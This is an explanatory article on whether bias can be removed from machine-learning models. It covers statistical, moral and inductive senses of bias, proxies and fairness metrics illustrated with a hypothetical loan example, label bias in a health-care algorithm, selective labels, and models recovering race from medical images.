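# Whether Bias in Machine Learning Can Be Removed, and What Dropping Sensitive Attributes Achieves

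## What does it mean to call a learned model biased?

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system tends to produce worse results for some groups of people than for others. The subject developed around programs that sort people, which banks use to choose borrowers, employers to filter job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Many of these programs are made with machine learning, a family of methods for building programs from recorded examples instead of hand-written rules.

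Researchers and journalists have documented many cases in which learned models disadvantage groups that anti-discrimination law protects, but they disagree about why. Some hold that finding patterns in data about people will always carry old inequalities forward. Others blame particular choices of data, target and decision rule, which could have been different. Statisticians, computer scientists and lawyers also use the word "bias" to mean different things, which adds to the confusion.

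### From examples to decisions

Most of the systems in dispute use supervised learning. A developer starts with records of past cases. Each record contains features, such as an applicant's income, credit history and address, and a label, the outcome someone later recorded, such as whether the applicant repaid. Training is a search for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible. The developer then applies that rule, the model, to new people whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

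For a yes-or-no outcome, the model usually produces a score. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the ideal score in its chapter *Classification* as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the features and Y for the outcome. This is the share of people with features x who have the outcome. Somebody then turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and approving everyone at or above it. The best threshold is one half if wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally bad, and higher if wrongly approving is worse.

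A score describes a set of people more than it describes any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example that a score of 0.7 for reoffending can be accurate if seven in ten people who receive it reoffend, even though a particular person among them does not.

There is as much reason to doubt the label as the score. Developers often want to predict something that nobody can record directly, so they train on a stand-in, such as arrests for crime or sales for job performance. A model can therefore predict its labels very well and still fail to predict what its users care about. The same textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, notes that "creditworthiness" is a construct that arose from the business of extending credit, not an inherent property of people.

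### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, an estimate is biased if on average it differs from the true value. *Introduction* gives the hypothetical example of Amazon delivery estimates that are consistently a few hours too early. Anyone can check for this bias by comparing the estimates with actual arrival times. Statistical bias need not involve social groups, but it can. For example, a credit model would be statistically biased against women if its scores for them ran ten points below the rate at which they repay.

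The same chapter uses Amazon to illustrate a different complaint. In 2016 Bloomberg journalists looked at which neighbourhoods the company had chosen for free same-day delivery. In many US cities, a Black resident's chance of living in one of these neighbourhoods was less than half that of a white resident. Amazon answered that it had chosen on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. Even if every cost estimate behind the choice was correct, the objection remains, because it concerns who went without the service in cities with a long history of racial segregation. The chapter remarks that nobody would have made much of it if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. "Bias" here means an unjust disadvantage to a group, and comparing estimates with outcomes cannot settle whether a disadvantage is unjust.

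Computer scientists also use "bias" to mean the assumptions a learning method needs to generalize from data. Any finite set of records fits more than one general rule. Suppose 80% of borrowers from some district have repaid in each of the last five years. Those records fit the rule "80% of them repay", but they fit equally well the rule "80% of them repay until this year, and half of them after that". The records don't favor either rule, so a learning method needs further assumptions to choose between them. These assumptions are called its inductive bias, a term that goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's work around 1980. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares them to the human visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which lets people see a shaded circle on flat paper as a bump or a hollow. Without some such assumption, neither people's eyes nor algorithms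 could go beyond the data they receive. Johnson writes that "bias exists anywhere induction does", and some writers build on this idea to argue that no learned model can be free of bias. But inductive bias is neither good nor bad in itself, and Johnson says that a further account is needed to separate the harmful cases from the useful ones.

A model can be biased in one of these senses and not in another. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define bias as systematic deviation from some norm, and they insist on naming the norm. In one of their examples, racism at a university holds back students from minority groups, and a model trained on the university's records correctly predicts that these students are less likely to succeed. The model has no statistical bias relative to the records, but it may do serious harm, judged by a moral norm, if the university uses it to decide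 whom to admit. If the university used the same model to decide who gets extra support, the same students might gain. So to judge whether a model is morally biased, one has to know how it is used as well as its code.

Some definitions combine these meanings. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers inaccurate results as well as unjust and discriminatory ones. Birhane also reports the objection that the term is so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental technical fault. The objection is fair, but people who ask whether bias can be removed from machine learning mostly do mean unjust disadvantage. They care about statistical error and inductive bias chiefly as possible causes of that disadvantage.

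### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute, also called a sensitive attribute, is a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. For US lenders, the protected attributes under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The textbook's chapter *Relative notions of fairness* explains that race and sex stand out because whole societies have been organised around them. Race or sex can therefore limit someone's access to jobs, education, credit and housing all at once, whereas a person turned away by one eccentric employer can go to another.

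A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Johnson imagines a careful evaluator who judges applicants to a mathematics programme on test scores alone and avoids any information about their gender. If women score lower because they had less access to test preparation, the evaluator's method can still be biased against them. A blind model is in the same position because it does not receive the protected attribute as an input, whereas an aware model does. Using blind models is called fairness through unawareness.

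Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate justification. The distinction matters for machine learning because a model that doesn't use the protected attribute will seldom look like disparate treatment but may well have a disparate impact.

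It is in dispute whether US law prohibits disparate impact in lending. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them in credit. For decades federal regulators interpreted the credit statute as allowing them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, reverses that interpretation. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Mortgages can still be challenged under the Fair Housing Act, as can loans in states whose laws recognise disparate impact, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. The rule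 therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans.

### A loan example

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 400 applicants live in the North district and 100 in the South district. In group B, 100 live in North and 400 in South. In both groups, 80% of the applicants in North would repay a loan, and 60% of those in South would.

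The lender uses a blind model whose only feature is the district. Trained on accurate records, the model gives everyone in North a score of 80% and everyone in South a score of 60%. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 70%, so it approves all applicants from North and refuses all applicants from South. That threshold would suit a lender who earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default. Such a lender would earn an average of $100 on each loan in North (0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 700) and lose an average of $100 on each loan in South.

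| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 380 of 500 (76%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Approved | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay (true positive rate) | 320 of 380 (84.2%) | 80 of 320 (25%) |
| Approved, among those who would default (false positive rate) | 80 of 120 (66.7%) | 20 of 180 (11.1%) |
| Repay, among those approved | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

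"Positive" here means repaying, or a decision to approve. Many credit models instead predict default as the positive outcome, which swaps the false positive and false negative rates and causes a lot of confusion.

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness, but *Classification* reduces them to three basic kinds. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means approval, Y = 1 means repayment, R is the score and G is the group.

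**Demographic parity** requires the rate of favourable decisions, P(Ŷ = 1 | G), to be the same for every group. The lender's rates differ by 60 percentage points. A looser version requires only that the lower rate be at least 80% of the higher one, a threshold that some writers connect with a rule of thumb in US disparate-impact law. The lender's ratio is 25%. Demographic parity ignores who would repay, so a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen borrowers would then default more often and leave their group with a worse record.

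**Equalized odds** requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, G) must be the same for every group, both among people who would repay and among people who would not. The test compares how the lender's mistakes affect each group. The lender refuses 240 of the 320 people in group B who would repay, but only 60 of the 380 in group A. Among people who would not repay, those in group A are six times as likely as those in group B to get a loan. If the repayment records used as labels are themselves unfair, however, equal error rates measured against them prove little.

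**Calibration by group** requires each score to equal the observed outcome rate among the people who receive it, in every group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G) = r. The lender's model meets this requirement exactly, since 80% of people with a score of 80% repay in each group, as do 60% of those with a score of 60%.

The equality in the last row of the table is a separate fact, and it holds only because this simple example has just one score above the threshold. If the lender lowered the threshold to 60%, it would approve everybody, and 76% of group A's borrowers would repay, compared with 64% of group B's, even though no score had changed. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) addresses the general problem that even perfectly calibrated scores usually give unequal repayment rates among approved borrowers when a lender applies a single threshold.

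Ordinary training also tends to pass the test of calibration by group without any special effort, because it aims at the ideal score, which is calibrated for every group. In the textbook's example, a standard model trained without a fairness constraint to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. According to the textbook, this result should be expected where the features contain the group or allow a model to infer it. A lender who points to calibration is therefore often pointing to something ordinary training would have produced anyway. The lender in the example passes this test but fails the other two. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot pass all three.

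An aware model, which also uses the group, would produce the same scores, approvals and figures in the table. Within each district the two groups repay at the same rate, so the group adds no information once the model has the district: P(Y = 1 | district, group) = P(Y = 1 | district). The gap arose without the lender using the group because district is a strong proxy for it here. Someone who guessed each applicant's group from the district alone would be right 80% of the time.

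The size of the gap comes from the threshold. The share of people living in North is 60 percentage points higher in group A than in group B. Living in North raises the chance of repaying by 20 points, so the base rates differ by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. But it raises the chance of approval from zero to 100%, so the approval rates differ by 60 points. The threshold makes the difference in approvals five times the difference in repayment, even though the data and score are correct and group membership is not an input.

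In the statistical sense, this model is unbiased towards both groups. Whether it is unjust depends on matters that the table leaves out, such as why people in South repay less often and whether a lender may judge them by their neighbours. Real lenders use many more features than district, and their records may be wrong. For them, it remains open whether anyone can remove gaps like the one between 80% and 20%, and whether withholding the protected attribute from the model helps remove them.

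## How does discrimination arise when nobody intends it?

The lender in the loan example had accurate records and still refused most of group B. Most developers have worse data. They have to choose what to predict, and they train on records that other people made for other purposes. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes how these ordinary steps can put a protected group at a disadvantage. An employer could rig the steps on purpose, but Barocas and Selbst thought the resulting discrimination was almost always unintentional, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court.

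### Choosing what to predict

An employer that wants a model to find good employees could use sales, managers' ratings or length of service as the label, and each choice favours different people. A model that predicts length of service will give lower scores to any group whose members tend to leave early, even if they leave because their colleagues treat them badly.

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied the scores that one widely used tool gave to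 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had the tool's inputs and the patients' later bills, diagnoses and test results. Outside researchers seldom get this much data, and it allowed the team to look for the cause of a disparity as well as its size.

The tool did not receive the patients' race. It used a year of insurance claims, with details such as age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, and was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

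At the cut-off score for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

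Yet the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Anyone who tested calibration by group against the tool's own label would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may lack transport or time off work, and some Black patients distrust the health system or get worse treatment from it. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, an accurate forecast of spending had to understate Black patients' needs.

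The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, all without race, that differed only in the label they were trained to predict.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
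| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels, yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

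The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same inputs and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. The experiment compared scores and not treatment, so we can't tell from it whether any patients became healthier. The true gap may also be larger than these figures, because people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses.

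### Labels that are themselves unfair

The hospital's cost figures were accurate, but in other cases the label is someone's past judgement or a mistake. In *Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) treats predicting a biased human decision and mismeasuring an outcome as separate sources of bias.

Barocas and Selbst give an example of a program that copied human decisions. The medical school at St George's Hospital in London built it to sort applicants based on the school's past admissions decisions. The staff who made those decisions had disfavoured women and members of ethnic minorities, and the program did the same. Training a model to predict such decisions more accurately makes it reproduce the prejudice more closely.

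Differences in record-keeping can also cause label bias. Suppose that in the loan example 80% of applicants in each district would repay in full. The North branch overlooks late payments, but the South branch records anyone who pays late as a defaulter, and a quarter of the South borrowers who repay in full pay late at least once. The recorded repayment rate is then 80% in North and 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 60% in South. The lender's model learned to score the two districts at 80% and 60% from these same figures.

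The lender cannot tell from these records whether people in South repay less often or its own staff record them more harshly. The recorded rate depends on two unknowns, the true rate and the share of good borrowers whom the branch mislabels. More records of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the recorded rate, 60%.

If the true rates are equal, each group contains 400 people who would repay, and the lender approves 320 of them in group A and 80 in group B. The lender also loses money, because the 500 loans it refuses in South would have earned an average of $100 each. Nobody at the South branch considered anyone's group, but most of group B lives in South, so the branch's strict decisions mislabel 20% of the good borrowers in group B and only 5% of those in group A.

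A model trained on tainted labels can look good under standard evaluation, as Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. Developers check the model's predictions against records held back from training, but those records contain the same errors. To find the mistake, the lender would need evidence from outside the label, such as the dates and amounts of payments or the instructions each branch gave its staff.

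### Who gets into the records

A training set can also contain too few people from a group. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), by Harini Suresh and John Guttag, describes a researcher whose model for detecting heart attacks misses more cases in women. She suspects that her hospital records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she looks for more such records. If she is right, the extra records should help, but they would not help the lender with the strict South branch. Facial recognition programs were about ten times less accurate at determining the gender of Black women than of white men, and the usual explanation is again a shortage of examples. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, attributes the failure to training sets with few Black or female faces. An overall accuracy figure can easily hide such failures. If a program is wrong about half of a group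 that makes up 10% of its users, and right about everyone else, its overall error rate is only 5%.

Sometimes past decisions determine who is in the data. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and police find out whether pedestrians carry contraband only if they search them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on a prejudiced decision-maker's records can favor the group that the decision-maker was prejudiced against.

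For example, a loan officer might interview applicants from groups A and B who look identical on paper, and judge their prospects accurately using impressions that never enter the files. In each group, a third of the applicants have a 50% chance of repaying, a third have a 70% chance and a third have a 90% chance. The officer lends to people from group A who have at least a 70% chance, but is prejudiced against group B and demands 90% from its members. Of the borrowers in the files, 80% from group A and 90% from group B repay. The officer's prejudice let only the best applicants from group B into the data, so an aware model trained on these borrowers will score group B higher, even though applicants in both groups have an average repayment chance of 70%.

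Rambachan and Roth prove the general result for police searches. In their model, an officer searches white pedestrians whose chance of carrying contraband is at least c, and Black pedestrians whose chance is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officer's prejudice. Let μ be the true average chance for Black pedestrians with the same recorded features, and let U be the amount by which the officer's unrecorded impressions raise or lower it for one person. A model trained on past searches then predicts

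μ + E[U | U ≥ c − τ − μ],

which is the true average plus the average of U among the people searched. As τ rises, officers search Black pedestrians who look less and less suspicious, so the second term shrinks and the predicted risk falls. The prediction for white pedestrians stays the same. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

The result assumes that outcomes are missing for everyone the decision-maker passed over, that the prejudice works like a different threshold for one group, and that the decision-maker has useful information that the files lack. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, which they aren't if police plant or ignore evidence. The developer must train only on the selected people, without correcting for how they were selected, and the model's inputs must include group membership or features that determine it exactly. If the features determine it only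 partly, the effect can be in either direction.

A developer who changes what the model predicts can undo the reversal. In the loan officer example, three ways of using the same files give these scores:

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among people who got a loan | 80% | 90% |
| Whether the officer approved the application | 67% | 33% |
| Repayment, counting everyone refused as not having repaid | 53% | 30% |

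The program at St George's predicted approval, and Rambachan and Roth prove that such a model inherits the prejudice in those decisions. So does a model that treats missing outcomes as failures. That mistake is easy to make with police data, because an undetected crime looks the same as no crime, and police find more crime where they look harder.

Rambachan and Roth checked the theory with records of pedestrian stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some searches to create artificial data sets with different degrees of bias, and left the officers' stated reasons for each stop out of the final model. As the bias against Black pedestrians grew, fewer of them fell in the riskier half of predictions about contraband, and more did in the two alternative exercises. This confirms that the mechanism works on realistic data. But the researchers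 created the prejudice in the data themselves, so the simulation can't show how often real prejudice takes this form.

Bias reversal does not make a model fair or accurate either. In the example, group B's score of 90% is further from the truth than group A's score of 80%. If an officer had deliberately favoured group B instead, a model trained on that officer's loans would score group B too low relative to group A.

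### Features and rules that suit the majority

Even when the labels are correct and every group has plenty of records, the features may describe some people less precisely than others. Barocas and Selbst give the example of employers who judge applicants by the reputation of their university. If capable members of a minority often attend less famous universities for reasons unrelated to ability, these employers will overlook them, even though a more detailed assessment would have shown their ability.

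The lender's district feature may be just as crude, in which case group B suffers because the lender knows too little about its members. Suppose records of rent payments would divide the 500 applicants in South into 300 with a 90% chance of repaying and 200 with a 15% chance. Their average chance is still 60%, so a lender who sees only the district refuses all 500. With the rent records, it would approve the 300. If the mix of South applicants is the same in both groups, approvals would rise from 80% to 92% in group A and from 20% to 68% in group B. The gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to 24, and the lender would earn an extra $60,000 before paying for the records.

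A different problem, known as aggregation, arises when one rule has to serve groups that follow different patterns. Suppose 900 people belong to a majority and 100 to a minority, and half of each group has a high value of some feature x. In the majority, everyone with a high x succeeds and everyone with a low x fails. In the minority, the reverse is true.

The most accurate rule for a blind model that receives only x is to predict success for high x and failure for low x. This rule is right about all 900 members of the majority and wrong about all 100 members of the minority, so it is 90% accurate. The reverse rule would be 10% accurate, and predicting the same outcome for everyone would be 50% accurate. Among people with a high x, 450 of 500 succeed, so the model gives them a score of 90%. That score is correct for the population as a whole, but the actual success rate among people with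 a high x is 100% in the majority and zero in the minority.

The labels in this example are correct and the sample matches the population, so adding a million more records would produce the same rule. Training on equal numbers from each group wouldn't help either, because half of the people at each value of x would then succeed, and x would no longer predict anything. An aware model could learn one rule for each group and be right about everyone, and so could a blind model whose other features revealed the group.

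Real groups rarely follow exactly opposite patterns, but milder differences do occur. In *How big data is unfair*, Moritz Hardt argues that machine learning could be unfair even with unbiased training data. He gives the example of a website that tries to detect fake names. An unusual name is a reason for suspicion in a culture where most people share a small stock of names, but not in one where many names are unique. A model that learns mainly from the first culture will wrongly flag real people from the second.

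### Which faults do the most harm?

Laws and technical standards on discrimination by AI strongly emphasise representative data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested whether underrepresentation deserves so much attention. They altered the training data in seven data sets that fairness researchers often use: five tables on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, and two collections of medical images. They created underrepresentation by removing some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, and label bias by changing a chosen share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They also strengthened proxies by adding a noisy copy of the protected attribute, or weakened them by removing the features that best predicted it. They left the test data unaltered so that they could measure the harm against the original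 labels.

Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than the literature usually assumes, while label bias combined with proxies could be far more damaging. The loan example suggests why. If people in both groups repay for the same reasons, a model can learn most of what it needs about group B from group A's records. A model trained on wrong labels learns a false pattern, but it can't apply that pattern to one group and not the other unless its features help tell the groups apart. The South branch's strictness did so much damage because the errors occurred in one district, and district was a strong proxy for group.

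This ranking may not hold everywhere. In the aggregation example and the failures of facial recognition, the groups differ in the pattern a model has to learn, so a lack of examples can matter a great deal. The original labels in the seven data sets may also be biased. One data set records whether defendants reoffended, which researchers can observe only through the justice system. Still, the experiments give developers a good reason to examine their labels before spending money to collect more records.

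### Is the fault in the data or in the algorithm?

In June 2020, Twitter users shared a picture showing that a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the program's training photographs showed mostly white people, and that the same program trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, disagreed with him in the argument that followed.

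Stinson, a philosopher, thinks the two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by "algorithm". Calling an algorithm biased sounds absurd if the word means pure mathematics, but a whole system that a police force or company uses can clearly be biased. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for carrying out a particular task, and argues that such rules can be biased for one task and harmless for another.

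One of Stinson's examples is alphabetical order. In US census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. This difference is harmless when a conference assigns guests to registration desks alphabetically. But in 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically before they had hired enough teachers, and pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait an extra two weeks. Stinson notes that fixing the data in this case would mean forcing people to change their surnames.

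The example shows that correct data and a neutral rule can produce discrimination. It is weaker evidence against LeCun, because he was talking about programs that learn from data and alphabetical order is not learned. Sara Hooker's 2021 essay *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* extends the argument to learned models. Hooker points to techniques that developers use to shrink a model or protect the privacy of its training records. These techniques can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while sharply increasing errors on kinds of examples that are rare in the data. Two developers with identical data can therefore build models that treat a minority very differently.

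LeCun's explanation of the Obama picture is plausible, but Hooker and Stinson are right that it doesn't cover every case. Ordinary training minimises average error, so a group that makes up a tenth of the data has about a tenth of the influence on the result. That weighting is a decision about the learning method. In the aggregation example, it leads to a rule that fails the whole minority even though every record is correct. A defender of LeCun could answer that the data lacked each person's group, but developers often leave the group out deliberately, hoping to prevent discrimination.

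## How can a model use an attribute it was never given?

Leaving a person's group out of the data hides it from a model only if nothing else in the data reveals it. In the loan example, an applicant's district was enough to guess the group correctly 80% of the time. Even when no single feature reveals that much, dozens of weaker ones can do so together. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on algorithmic discrimination, calls this redundant encoding. Its example is advertising based on months or years of a person's online activity, where group membership may be "embedded holographically in the history". The paper describes redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, as a well-known form of it.

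### How weak clues add up

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a company records ten features of each person, such as whether they shop at a certain supermarket or own a certain phone. Each feature is 1.5 times as common in B as in A. Before the company looks at any of them, the odds that a person belongs to B are even. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies those odds once for each feature the person has:

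P(B | x₁, …, x₁₀) / P(A | x₁, …, x₁₀) = P(B) / P(A) × P(x₁ | B) / P(x₁ | A) × … × P(x₁₀ | B) / P(x₁₀ | A)

For a person with all ten features, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. One feature alone gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Few people have all ten features, and each missing one is evidence that a person belongs to A. If 60% of B and 40% of A have each feature, the odds are about 5 to 1 that someone with seven of the ten belongs to B, and even for someone with five. Guessing people's groups this way would be right 73% of the time with ten features and 98% with 100.

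Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the features are independent within each group. Correlated features usually add less because they partly repeat each other. If the same people always have all ten features, the ten together are no more informative than one, and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. With less overlap, each feature after the first might be only 1.1 times as common in B among people who have the earlier ones. All ten together would then give odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a 78% probability of being in B. Real features overlap to some degree, so 100 of them will reveal less than 100 independent ones.

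Deleting the strongest proxy achieves little when many others remain. If the lender has the 100 independent features as well as the district, together they identify an applicant's group 98.4% of the time. Without the district, by far the best single predictor, accuracy falls only to 97.8%. To hide the group, the lender would have to delete most of what it knows about its applicants. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online course text, points out that developers cannot always foresee which combinations of features will approximate the protected attribute, so they cannot easily tell which ones to delete.

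A blind model does not need to guess anyone's group in order to reproduce its effect. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B repay their loans, and the features predict repayment only because they are related to group. The most accurate score is then

r(x) = 0.8 × P(A | x) + 0.6 × P(B | x).

A person with all ten features in the first example would get a score of 60.3%, compared with 60% from an aware model. Training optimizes the weights only to predict repayment, but they produce almost the same score as using the group directly.

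### Race in medical images

Medical imaging provides surprising evidence that models can recover a hidden attribute. Radiologists widely assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, using about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections and smaller sets of other scans. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen person outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

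For Black patients, the models reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays. They still reached 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from a collection they had not been trained on. The AUC was 0.96 for chest CT scans, about 0.9 for X-rays of the hand and neck, and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers then degraded chest X-rays in various ways to find where the information was.

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
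|---|---|
| Reducing them to 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Reducing them to 4 × 4 pixels | Still better than chance |
| Adding noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Covering the regions that seemed to matter most to the model | 0.67 or higher |
| Clipping the brightest areas to remove information about bone density | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Keeping only one ninth of the image | Almost unchanged in most cases |

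The models also performed well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

Simple explanations did not account for these results. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. However, a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which suggests that disease played a larger part than those scores indicate. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the features responsible, and they warned that it might be impossible to make such models "colorblind" by removing features.

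Later studies suggest that much of the signal comes from which patients get scanned and how staff take the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) examined ultrasound videos of the heart. In one hospital's standard view, the team's models recovered race with AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60. The team then changed how closely age or sex matched race in the training data, which moved the AUC from 0.53 to 0.85. In the most lopsided data, for example, all the white patients were men and all the others were women, so a model could predict race by recognising sex.

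Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarise other research that found similar shortcuts in X-rays. Technical details, such as the position from which staff took the X-ray, contribute a great deal to predictions of race, and a model can identify race just from how many pixels have each shade of grey. *RadDiff* (2026) likewise concludes that non-biological differences between images largely explain the predictions, and suggests that hospitals standardise how they take images. Standardising might weaken the signal, but these differences don't fully explain it, since Gichoya and colleagues could recover race even from images from a single hospital or type of equipment.

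Numerical records can also reveal race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### Recovering an attribute and using it

If researchers can train a model to recover race from an image, the image contains information about race, but a model trained for another purpose may not use it. In the repayment formula above, if 70% of each group repaid, everyone would get a score of 70%, no matter how clearly their features revealed their group.

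Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a small additional classifier to predict race from the numbers the diagnostic model computed. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below the results of models trained from the start to predict race. They also cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in diagnostic models as in a model trained on ordinary photographs. If diagnostic models relied heavily on race, one would expect them to contain more racial information than the photograph model. Standard models miss disease more often in Black patients, but according to Sutariya and Petersen, this gap tends to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

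Other evidence suggests that some diagnostic models do use race. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports on a 2024 MIT study in which models seemed to use race, gender and age as shortcuts when making diagnoses. Models may well differ in whether they use race, so a hospital learns little about its own model by checking whether race is recoverable. It would do better to compare the model's errors across groups, as Gichoya and colleagues recommend.

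### Johnson's proxy problem

A model may use a hidden attribute without having any identifiable rule about it in its code. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson shows why with a toy program in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020). A programmer collects records of many people, labels each person as good or bad with computers, and arranges them along a line by age. The program classifies a new person by the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the five people closest in age and adopts the label that most of them have. If the older people in the records are mostly bad with computers, the program will label a new older person the same way. It has no rule about old people and only measures distances, so the stereotype comes from how the examples are arranged along the line.

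Suppose the programmer now deletes age and arranges people by how much they trust Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65 in 2016. If trust in the channel rises with age, older people will again mostly have older neighbours, and the program will tend to give them the same label as before. If the programmer deletes this feature too, another that correlates with both age and the label can take its place, a difficulty Johnson calls the proxy problem.

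Deleting proxies can also make decisions less accurate. In one of Johnson's examples, a philosophy department hides applicants' names to avoid bias against women, and relies on their publications instead. But women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty and write only 14–16% of the papers in philosophy journals, so publication record is partly a proxy for sex. If the department ignores publications as well, it loses what looks like reasonable evidence about who will succeed. Johnson sees this as a dilemma, because the more proxies a decision-maker gives up, the less accurate its decisions are likely to become. But the standards of accuracy are also open to dispute, because unequal institutions helped to shape them. A department that measured success differently would build in other contestable values. Johnson concludes that there is no purely algorithmic solution.

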